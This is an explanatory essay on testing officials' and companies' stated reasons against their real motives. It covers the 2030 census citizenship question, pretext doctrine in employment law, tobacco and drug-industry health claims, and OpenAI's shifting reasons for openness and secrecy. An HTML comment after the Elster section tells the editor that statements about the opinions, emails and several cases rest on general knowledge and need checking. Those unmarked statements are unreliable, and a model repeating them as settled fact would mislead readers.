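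The dispute returned in Trump's second term, when he called in August 2025 for a new census that would exclude people without legal status. The following February, NPR's *Trump officials propose testing a citizenship question* (2026) reported that the field test for the 2030 census would use a long survey form that asks about citizenship. The Independent reported that the Bureau did not respond when asked why it had chosen that form.

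In September 2026 the administration proposed leaving noncitizens without green cards out of the count that allocates House seats, and dropping the census questions on race and ethnicity. Anderson (2026), in *The 2030 Census is in Trouble*, interprets the plans as also including a citizenship question. The administration has to send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027, according to WYSO's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Excluding these noncitizens from the count was still only a proposal in mid-November 2026. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expects the administration to adopt the exclusion largely unchanged and thinks a later administration is more likely than the courts to stop it.

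The stated reason is now a constitutional argument. *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (Census Bureau, 2026) argues that the Constitution counts people by their usual residence, which involves "an element of allegiance". Critics reply that the Fourteenth Amendment requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each state", with no mention of citizenship. Anyone can check both readings against the text and past practice, regardless of what officials hope to gain from theirs.

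### False explanations in employment law

Courts have much more experience with pretexts in employment discrimination cases, where employers seldom admit a forbidden motive. Since *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), judges have usually analyzed these cases in three steps. The employee first shows facts that make discrimination plausible, for example that she was qualified for a job and the employer kept looking for somebody else. The employer must then give a lawful reason for its decision. The employee then tries to prove that this reason is a pretext.

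In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a Missouri halfway house said it had dismissed Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, for breaking rules. The trial judge did not believe this, because the managers had overlooked similar or worse violations by others. But he thought they might have acted on a personal grudge, which the law on race discrimination does not forbid. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a false explanation allows a court or jury to infer discrimination but does not compel it to. The dissenters complained that the ruling gave employers a reason to lie.

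Roger Reeves, the plaintiff in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), was fired from a factory at 57, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He persuaded a jury that the records were sound and that his age was the real reason. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. The justices held that an employee's initial case, together with proof that the employer's explanation is false, can be enough for a jury to find discrimination without further evidence of the motive.

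An example with invented numbers shows why both rulings make sense. Suppose a juror initially thinks there is a 60% chance that an employer dismissed a man for misconduct, a 20% chance that it was because of his race, and a 20% chance that it was because of a grudge. If she just finds the manager unconvincing and ignores what he says, her estimates don't change, because her disbelief alone isn't new evidence.

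If the employee proves that the manager invented the misconduct, that rules out the first explanation. The other two rise to 50% each if employers with either motive are equally likely to invent a reason. The employee still loses, since he has to show that discrimination was more likely than not. But an employer has more to fear from admitting discrimination than from admitting a grudge. If 90% of employers who discriminate would invent a reason, and only 60% of those with a grudge would, the probability of discrimination rises to 60% and he wins. The answer depends on facts that vary between workplaces, so it makes sense to leave the inference to the jury.

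In many American courts, the employee also has to prove that the employer didn't believe the stated reason. An employer who honestly but mistakenly believed that a worker was stealing has not used a pretext.

Ross's challengers had an easier task than Hicks did. A government agency must explain its decisions, so they won by showing that Ross's explanation was contrived. They had also accused him of discriminating against immigrants of colour, but the trial judge found that they had not proved it. Most private employers in America can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, so a worker who sues for discrimination has to prove that the employer's motive was discriminatory.

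The two areas of law also treat mixed motives differently. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had refused to make a woman a partner partly because colleagues found her unfeminine. Congress later changed the law on race and sex discrimination so that an employee can now win by showing that race or sex was one motive among several, although the employer does not have to pay damages if it proves it would have made the same decision anyway. Under Roberts's approach, by contrast, an agency's decision can stand if its stated reason is genuine, even if the agency also had a political one. The rules differ because the law forbids employers to act on race or sex but does not forbid cabinet secretaries to act on politics.

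### Whether insincerity spoils a sound justification

Whether a citizenship question would have helped enforce the Voting Rights Act did not depend on Ross's motives, so denying that it would have helped because of those motives would be the genetic fallacy. Philosophers disagree about whether he would have wronged anyone by offering a sound reason that did not motivate him.

Public reason, an idea that John Rawls made prominent, holds that citizens and officials should justify important laws by reasons that people of different religions and philosophies can accept. Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) that they should also believe the reasons they offer. In his view, people deliberate in public partly to find out which reasons are mistaken, and they cannot correct a speaker's real reasons if he keeps those to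 himself. Refuting the voting rights argument in 2017 would probably not have changed Ross's mind, because his staff would have looked for another argument.

Requiring officials to believe the reasons they give is less strict than requiring them to act on those reasons. A legislator may vote for a park because it will be near her house and still sincerely believe that the benefit to the city justifies the cost. Ross might have met the less strict requirement if he believed that voting rights enforcement was reason enough for the question, even though he wanted the question for another reason. Roberts applied the stricter one, asking whether the stated reason had played a part in the decision.

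Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, had already made the best-known case for tolerating some insincerity. In work on constitutional assemblies in the 1990s, he described what he called the civilising force of hypocrisy. Speakers in public debates usually cannot say that they want something because it benefits them, so they appeal to the common good, which limits what they can propose. If a proposal matches their interests too perfectly, listeners will recognise the real motive, so speakers have to give something up. They will also look like opportunists if they drop a principle they have relied on when it no longer suits them.

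The census case partly supports Elster. Ross's appeal to voting rights invited people to ask whether the question was the best way to get the data. The Census Bureau could offer a cheaper method that served the stated purpose, and the refusal to discuss it became evidence against him. If he had said only that a census should ask about citizenship, the Bureau's offer would have been irrelevant.

However, the appeal to voting rights constrained Ross because opponents could sue, a judge could order his department to produce its emails, and the printing deadline left little time to find another reason, not because it persuaded him to drop the question. Elster's mechanism depends on listeners who can compare a proposal with the principle offered for it and penalize the speaker for a mismatch. Schwartzman's requirement matters most where listeners cannot do this, since they then have little protection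 except the speaker's honesty.

<!-- Note to the editor, not part of the report: S5 (the text of the opinions) is deliberately unused. The researcher's note says the tool barred this case's Cornell page and said not to look for it at another address. Unmarked statements about the opinions, the emails, the events of 2019, the employment cases, Schwartzman and Elster therefore rest on general knowledge and should be checked against permitted sources. -->

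## Tobacco and drug companies' claims about health

On 4 January 1954 most of the large American cigarette companies ran a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers. Scientists had just reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, and several studies had found far more smokers among lung cancer patients than among other people. The companies replied that they treated people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research into tobacco and health. Their files did not become public for about forty years.

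### The Frank Statement and the companies' files

Readers in 1954 could check some of the advertisement's claims. The companies claimed that the statistics against cigarettes could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life, and a reader could ask whether any of these was as closely linked to lung cancer as smoking was. But readers had only the companies' word that they believed their products were harmless and put health first. If the companies did put health first, they would warn their customers if research found that smoking was harmful.

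In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His review was one employee's judgement and does not prove what the directors believed. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

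The promise of research is harder to judge, because the companies did pay for some. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, their public relations adviser, John Hill, persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. The committee they set up funded real scientists, but much of the work concerned disease in general and could not settle whether cigarettes caused it. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memorandum contains the phrase "Doubt is our product". A reader who checked only whether the companies funded science would have concluded that they had kept their word.

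Few outsiders saw the tobacco companies' papers before the 1990s. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study based on the released files, explains that two legal settlements in 1998 and a later federal ruling required the companies to publish documents from lawsuits, though they still withhold some as privileged or confidential.

In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a racketeering case the Justice Department had begun in 1999, that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections on five subjects, which *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* lists as the harm from smoking, addiction, "light" and low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and second-hand smoke. After years of appeals, the corrections first ran on prime-time television and in major newspapers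 in November 2017.

An appeals court removed a line from the tobacco companies' court-ordered corrections saying that they had deliberately deceived the public, ruling that the law allowed the judge to prevent future fraud but not to punish past fraud. The corrections still said that the companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. Because a court had ordered the corrections, they were not evidence that the companies had become more candid. But viewers had good reason to believe them, since the companies could not choose what to admit.

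In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health official, reported from published evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer, so the public could know this without the tobacco companies' files. The files showed that people inside the companies had privately accepted things the companies denied in public, which is a strong reason to discount whatever else the companies say on their own authority.

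### Telling teenagers about the motive

Some health campaigners publicized the companies' motives to discourage smoking. Florida launched a campaign called "truth" in 1998, and a foundation created with money from that year's settlement between the states and the companies took it national in 2000. Its advertisements told teenagers how the industry had tried to recruit them. The files contained plenty of evidence, including a 1984 R.J. Reynolds report that described younger adults as the only source of replacement smokers. In one advertisement, young people piled body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent the people tobacco killed each day.

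Cigarette advertising long presented smoking as a form of independence. A teenager may see less independence in it once she learns that a company was counting on her to start. The company's wish to recruit teenagers isn't evidence about what cigarettes do to their lungs, but learning about it can put her off smoking even if she doesn't change her mind about any of the company's claims.

Campaigns against the tobacco industry seem to change what people think of it. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, a review of the research, describes a study in which Hersey and colleagues compared young adults in states with and without aggressive campaigns. The odds of believing that cigarette companies lie were 1.6 times as high in the states with aggressive campaigns. If half of young adults in the other states believed this, about 62% would believe it in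 the states with aggressive campaigns.

In a 2002 study of the national "truth" campaign, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds from before the launch and about ten months after it. They found that teenagers who had seen the advertisements held stronger views against tobacco. For a 2005 study, they used annual school surveys from 1997 to 2002 to compare parts of the country that had received different amounts of the advertising. Smoking among the pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. They attributed about 22% of that fall to the campaign, which implies that smoking would have fallen to about 19.6% without it.

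The decline had other causes, and their effects are hard to separate from the campaign's. Cigarette prices rose sharply after the 1998 settlement, and several states ran their own programmes. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but exposure to the advertising was not randomly assigned, so areas that saw more of it may have differed from the others in ways the data did not record.

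Florida ended its campaign, so researchers could also look for an effect by studying what happened afterward. In *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010) compared six surveys of Florida teenagers from the campaign years with surveys from 2004 and 2006. Smoking kept falling until 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or older. Dietz and colleagues conclude that campaigns need to be sustained. The later rise is consistent with that, but the continued fall after the advertisements stopped could mean either that their effect lasted or that something else had been reducing smoking all along.

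None of these studies isolates the effect of exposing a motive. The "truth" advertisements also gave facts about health, used young presenters and looked different from ordinary public health advertising, and any of these could have helped.

Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", at about the same time as the "truth" campaign. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed the same young people over time and asked which campaign they remembered. Those who remembered "truth" became more opposed to smoking and were less likely to start. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" became more likely to say they would smoke soon, though not significantly more likely to start. One of the study's four authors worked for the foundation that ran "truth", so readers who discount research because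 of its sponsor have reason to discount this study a little too.

Memory is also a poor measure of exposure, because teenagers who are already thinking about smoking may pay more attention to advertisements about it. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by matching surveys of more than 100,000 pupils with television ratings, which estimate how often teenagers in each area saw the tobacco companies' advertisements. Exposure to the advertisements aimed at teenagers had little relation to whether they smoked. Among older pupils, each additional viewing of advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking was associated with about 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month.

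A cigarette company can benefit from paying for an advertisement that tells teenagers not to smoke, even though the message appears to go against its interest. The company loses few customers if the advertisement persuades nobody, and it may gain a great deal if legislators conclude that they needn't restrict cigarette marketing. *Harmful Marketing* describes an industry programme that claimed to help parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states that were considering restrictions on marketing to young people, and collected endorsements from doctors and legislators. A company trying to reach parents would have had no particular reason to start in those states.

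Teenagers did not reliably see through tobacco companies' health advertising. In Farrelly and colleagues' 2002 study, those who had seen "Think. Don't Smoke" felt more favourably towards the tobacco companies than those who hadn't. By contrast, students in the experiments on admitted self-interest thought less of a cigarette maker that advertised its donations to cancer organisations.

### Doctors reading about invented drugs

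Drug companies also pay for research on their own products, and much of it is good. A doctor who dismisses all of it may deny her patients treatments that work. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors weigh a trial's funding against its quality.

Researchers sent 503 American internists, who specialise in treating adults, summaries of trials of three fictional drugs, and 269 replied. In the most rigorous version of one trial, neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the new cholesterol drug and who was taking an established one, and the trial counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths over three years. In the least rigorous version, both patients and doctors knew, and the trial lasted four months and measured only cholesterol. Each summary listed either a drug company or the National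 Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, as the funder, or did not mention funding. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* reproduces part of the material.

Doctors' willingness to prescribe a drug depended more on a trial's rigour than on who funded it. The odds of a higher willingness score were nearly five times as high for the most rigorous trials as for the least rigorous, and about twice as high for NIH-funded trials as for company-funded ones. But *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) quotes the study as saying that doctors marked down the companies' trials "independent of the trial's quality". Kesselheim and colleagues were concerned that even large, well-designed trials lost credibility.

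Distrust of industry may not explain all of that difference. Scientific American notes that the NIH funds only a small share of the proposals it receives, so its name may suggest that a trial is especially good. The notice about company funding also said that the lead author was a consultant to the company, which is another reason for doubt. But the NIH's prestige can't be the whole explanation, because doctors also trusted company-funded trials less than trials with no stated funder, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* notes.

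### The trials that nobody publishes

The New England Journal of Medicine printed the study with an editorial by its editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, called "Believe the Data". Drazen argued that readers should judge a trial by its design, the quality of its data and the fairness of its reporting, whoever paid for it. He added that researchers with NIH grants also have a stake in their results, because they want promotion and recognition. He also thought doctors owed patients the courtesy of believing the data, because patients had taken risks to produce it.

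Worst Pills, Best Pills' *A Healthy Dose of Skepticism Is Well Justified* (2012) accused Drazen of defending his journal's advertisers, but the advertising revenue doesn't weaken his argument.

*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on one of NEJM's own blogs, gives a better reply. It agrees that the full report of a trial matters most, but points out that a company can shape the evidence in ways the report doesn't reveal. The company may leave unfavourable trials unpublished, fail to report side effects, or replace the outcome it planned to measure with one that came out better. The published trial is still large, randomised and blinded. A reader can check whether its design supports its conclusion, but she has to trust the company not to have left anything out.

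Invented numbers show how much that could matter. Suppose half of all new drugs are better than the old ones, and a rigorous trial favours 80% of the better drugs and 5% of the rest. After reading one favourable trial, a doctor should be 94% confident that the drug is better. Now suppose the company runs four such trials of every drug and publishes a single favourable one if it gets any. Almost all the better drugs will have a favourable paper, but so will 19% of the others, and the same paper should leave her only 84% confident.

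If the trials were sloppy enough to favour 30% of the drugs that are no better, the same practice would lower her confidence from 73% to 57%. Rigorous trials therefore need a smaller discount, but they still need one. Drazen's advice to judge the methods would be enough only if doctors could see all the trials.

Companies' trials favour their own products. Scientific American cites Ridker and Torres's analysis of heart trials in three leading journals, in which 67.2% of trials funded only by for-profit organisations favoured the newer treatment, against 49.0% of those funded by non-profit organisations. Companies might have chosen to test better drugs, or picked weaker ones for comparison. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounted for both possibilities by comparing trials of the same antidepressants or antipsychotics that had different funders. For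 example, Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funders.

In her data, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker had sponsored the trial. Patients, doses and length of treatment were similar whoever paid, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. Unpublished trials accounted for most of the gap. The gap was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance in 2005. Readers can now see that a registered trial exists, so a company can no longer count on nobody noticing if it never publishes the result.

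Doctors can also use Oostrom's estimate as a rough guide to how much to discount a sponsored trial's results. Without the effect of sponsorship, a sponsored drug's average advantage over the other treatments in its trials would be about half as large. This estimate is for psychiatric drugs, many of them tested before trials were registered. The same discount would be too large for a recent trial whose sponsor had registered and published everything.

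### Whether doctors discount too much

Outside Kesselheim's experiment, doctors may discount company-funded research too little. According to NEJM's blog post, his participants knew that the study was about funding. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues did not tell their participants, 354 French general practitioners, what the study was testing. Each doctor read a summary of one of 75 real trials funded by drug companies. Naming the company raised average confidence in the conclusions by 0.2 points out of 10, and naming both the company and the researchers' financial ties lowered it by 0.4. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the study was designed to detect only a large effect.

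*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists and an invented antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a company had paid for it and 4.76 when it mentioned no company funding. The difference was not significant. Yet when asked afterwards, they agreed strongly that companies can influence results. They may have needed a reminder to apply what they knew, which Kesselheim's doctors had.

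The Dutch psychiatrists believed a favourable result less than an unfavourable one (4.29 versus 5.10), which makes sense if researchers tend to publish good news. It would make more sense to be most suspicious of good news from the drug's own maker and to give its bad news extra weight, because publishing bad news goes against the company's interest. The psychiatrists made no such distinction. A doctor who discounts everything a company publishes equally makes a similar mistake, and will underrate the company's most informative trials.

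Medical researchers seem to discount work somewhat when its authors disclose ties to companies. Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied more than 17,000 journal articles. Those that disclosed financial ties received over two and a half times as many citations as those that disclosed none, probably because companies seek out good researchers. To account for this, Leuz and colleagues looked at authors who disclosed a tie for the first time after journals tightened their rules, and counted citations to an article each had published earlier. These citations fell by up to 7% relative to citations to articles by similar authors who disclosed nothing. Citations are only a rough sign of belief, since researchers also cite work to criticise it.

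The fall affected articles that had disclosed no tie themselves. Readers may have guessed, reasonably, that the author already had a tie when the earlier article appeared, or they may have thought less of the author. Lesser-known researchers lost more than famous ones, perhaps because readers knew less about them from other sources.

People also apply the discount to very different kinds of company support, from running a whole trial to employing one of the authors or just supplying the drug. Absolutely Maybe's *There’s Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* discusses a 2022 review by Graham and colleagues, who found no adequate research on how bias varies with the amount of support. They found only one study of companies that merely supplied the drug, and it showed no effect. The blog warns that without better evidence, people can stretch the idea of a conflict of interest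 to discredit whatever results they dislike.

### Lower-risk tobacco products

Tobacco companies now sell products that they present as less harmful than cigarettes. Their word alone should carry very little weight with smokers, because the same companies once promoted "light" and low-tar cigarettes to people who were worried about their health. Judge Kessler later ordered them to admit that these cigarettes brought no significant reduction in harm.

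A company's health claim may be true even if its motive is to sell a product. In the early 1980s U.S. Tobacco sold small tobacco pouches called Skoal Bandits with the slogan "Take a pouch instead of a puff". *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning* recounts how a consumer group petitioned federal regulators in 1984 because the slogan implied that the pouches were safe. New York's attorney general also complained, and the company agreed to drop the slogan. A further deal let the company go ahead with a planned giveaway of tote bags at Yankee Stadium if each bag carried a sticker denying that the slogan implied that the pouches were a safe alternative to smoking.

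The critics were right that the pouches weren't safe, since smokeless tobacco can cause mouth cancer. But pouches can still be far less dangerous than cigarettes, because their users don't inhale smoke, which causes most of the harm from cigarettes. A smoker who concludes that the two must be equally harmful because a tobacco company says otherwise has discounted the company's claim too much.

Since 2009 American law has required tobacco companies to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration before they advertise a product as less risky. In 2019 the agency allowed Swedish Match to state that using its snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of lung cancer and several other diseases. In January 2025 it authorised the sale of 20 Zyn nicotine pouches made by Swedish Match, which Philip Morris International now owns. The agency found that the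 pouches contain much lower amounts of harmful substances than cigarettes, but it did not authorise the company to advertise them as less harmful.

A smoker can then rely on the agency instead of the company, as long as the company hasn't influenced the agency's sources. *Tobacco Company Efforts* examines an expert committee that advised the FDA on lower-risk products around 2000. The companies' scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated closely over what to tell the committee, although the paper cautions that the documents can't establish whether this changed its conclusions. Smokers who want a check independent of the company's data can look for laboratories that buy the pouches in shops and measure their contents.

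## OpenAI's reasons for openness and for secrecy

Because one of OpenAI's founders sued the others, the company's founding emails reached the public in about eight years, compared with about forty for the tobacco companies' files. Readers can now compare the company's stated reasons for sharing its work, and later for withholding it, with what its founders were writing to one another at the time.

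OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, previously at Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", would strongly encourage researchers to publish, and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) contrasted this with corporate laboratories, which often publish papers but let commercial interests guide the work.

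The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* also quotes Musk giving a safety reason for openness. He thought the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no person or small group had its powers alone.

### What the founders told one another

Three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent", he wrote, adding that he wasn't sure Brockman fully understood that. But Brockman had told him in November that the message mainly had to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk had replied that the general public mattered too, because there was a lot of value in having people root for them.

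OpenAI had good reason to worry about hiring. It first offered its founding staff salaries of $175,000, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make the founding staff large counteroffers, and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. A laboratory that cannot match its rivals' pay has to offer something else, and many researchers value the freedom to publish.

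On 2 January 2016 Musk received a message from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, according to the court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis warned that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous, and he linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues.

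Sutskever replied that the essay was concerned about what he called a hard takeoff, in which AI improves very suddenly once it reaches a certain level. If that happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

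Hassabis was competing with OpenAI for researchers, so he stood to gain if its openness looked reckless. Sutskever could assess the essay's argument himself, so he didn't need to trust Hassabis.

His email is good evidence that he believed the safety argument for later secrecy, because he was writing privately to colleagues and the conclusion was awkward for a laboratory that was recruiting on its openness. The idea was not new to them. In June 2015 Altman had expected a continuing discussion about which work to release, and an email published by OpenAI (2024) shows that in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The company's certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open-source its technology only "when applicable". In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval to tell a fact-checker at Wired magazine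 that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be for a potentially dangerous technology. So the founders were willing to tell a journalist that openness had limits, though they had left this out of the launch announcement.

They were less forthcoming about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from Sutskever's email that openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". Recruitment is the only reason he gave for sharing everything in the meantime, but he was answering a message about the dangers of openness and had no need to list its benefits. Musk's remark was about why they were issuing a press release, and a press release meant to attract staff can still describe the organisation accurately. To show that the public reason was a pretext, a critic would need evidence that the founders would have kept their research secret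 if they could have hired everyone they wanted without publishing it, and the emails contain no such evidence.

The omission still mattered to anyone who joined OpenAI to publish. A laboratory that shares research because sharing benefits everyone should keep sharing it for as long as that is true. One that shares it to attract staff can stop once it has enough money or prestige to attract them in other ways, and one that holds Sutskever's view should stop as its models become more powerful. A recruit who knew only the public reason would have expected openness to last longer than the founders did.

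The announcement also claimed a $1 billion funding commitment, which outsiders had to take on trust. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce the larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. The non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI (2024).

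### The ellipsis

Those funding figures come from OpenAI's March 2024 post answering Musk's lawsuit. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported the post mainly as evidence that Musk had supported turning the company into a business. OpenAI also wanted to show that he had never thought the mission required open-sourcing advanced AI. It quoted Sutskever's email as far as "share the science", replaced the recruitment clause that came next with an ellipsis, and then quoted Musk's "Yup".

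Readers could still find the missing words, because OpenAI attached a numbered note to the quotation and posted copies of the emails. VentureBeat quoted the recruitment clause from those copies the next day. The ellipsis therefore hid the clause only from people who read just the main text, though that was probably most readers.

The clause was unhelpful to OpenAI because it gave a self-interested reason for the early openness. It also confirmed that in January 2016 the plan was to share everything for some time, which suited Musk's case better than OpenAI's. Whatever OpenAI's reason for shortening the email, the rest of it still shows that Musk had agreed to less openness later.

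### GPT-2

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Ten months later, in February 2019, it introduced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the largest one because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

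Many researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused it of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI had shown the model to selected journalists before the announcement, and the resulting headlines about an AI too dangerous to release fitted the accusation. Attention was also worth money to OpenAI, which announced a month later that it had created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay investors a limited profit.

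OpenAI denied that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Karen Hao, a journalist who visited the company, reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2020 that OpenAI said it had made the decision after serious internal debate, and that even if withholding the model was excessive, it would set a precedent for more dangerous ones. The original announcement had already said that the AI community would need to work out rules for publication, so OpenAI did not invent this second reason after the first looked weak, though a suspicious listener might think so.

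The company then released larger versions in stages, while researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text generated by the three largest.

| Released | Parameters | Credibility rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

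In its follow-up reports, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI considered its own detector too unreliable to use alone, though it recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. The delay also offered less protection after August, when two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

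These findings support part of OpenAI's warning. The model could produce persuasive text and propaganda, but OpenAI found no sign that many people were using it that way. The absence of known misuse might mean that the company had exaggerated the danger, that the delay had given others time to prepare, or that nobody had noticed the misuse. None of these explanations would show whether the people who made the decision in February were sincere.

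OpenAI's conduct provides slightly more evidence of its motives. If it had withheld GPT-2 in order to sell it, it probably wouldn't have given the full model away nine months later. But it might well have done that if it wanted only publicity, which it had already received by then.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, over the internet. It gave three reasons for not releasing the model itself: the income would pay for its research, few people had the hardware to run so large a model, and the company could cut off customers who misused it. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, date the change in what "open" meant to the partial release of GPT-2, but GPT-3 was the first case in which secrecy also brought in revenue, and OpenAI gave that revenue as a reason.

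In March 2023 OpenAI published a report of almost a hundred pages on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. It attributed the omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. Because he had an obvious incentive to put safety first, his ranking is more credible than the reverse would have been.

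In the same interview he said that OpenAI had simply been wrong to share its research so openly. His 2016 email shows that he had expected from the start to stop sharing, but someone who read only the interview remark would think he had changed his mind as the technology advanced. In the interview, he may also have meant that even the early sharing was a mistake.

Giving two reasons did not win OpenAI much sympathy. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic said the report ended the "Open" in OpenAI. Critics of the GPT-2 decision in 2019 had doubted that misuse was the real reason, but critics of the GPT-4 report generally accepted that competition was a real reason and objected to the secrecy itself. This fits Forehand and Grier's experiments, in which companies lost trust by hiding an obvious benefit to themselves.

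It is weak support for their result, though, because much else had changed. In 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no products, and by 2023 it had many paying customers and billions of dollars from Microsoft. Nobody seems to have asked the same researchers on both occasions how far they trusted it. Admitting one self-interested reason also didn't stop some observers from suspecting another, that OpenAI was hiding its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever told The Verge that the data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reasons as the model's size.

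The accusations of insincerity may have been aimed at the wrong decision, because withholding GPT-2 may have been better evidence of concern about misuse than keeping GPT-4's details secret. In early 2019, a laboratory with nothing to sell had little to gain from withholding a model except attention. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all AI laboratories care enough about misuse to act on it. If half of those laboratories would have withheld GPT-2, and a tenth of the others would have done so for the attention, the decision should have raised an observer's belief in OpenAI's concern from 50% to 83%. If three tenths of the others would have withheld it, the observer's belief should have risen to 63%. By 2023, almost any company in OpenAI's position would have kept GPT-4's details to itself. If 95% of concerned companies and 90% of the others would have done so, the observer's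 belief rises from 50% to only 51%. Withholding GPT-2 would have been equally weak evidence only if unconcerned laboratories had been almost as willing as concerned ones to withhold a model they couldn't sell.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. One of Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitments to open-sourcing and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). But most of the new evidence about motives concerned money and control.

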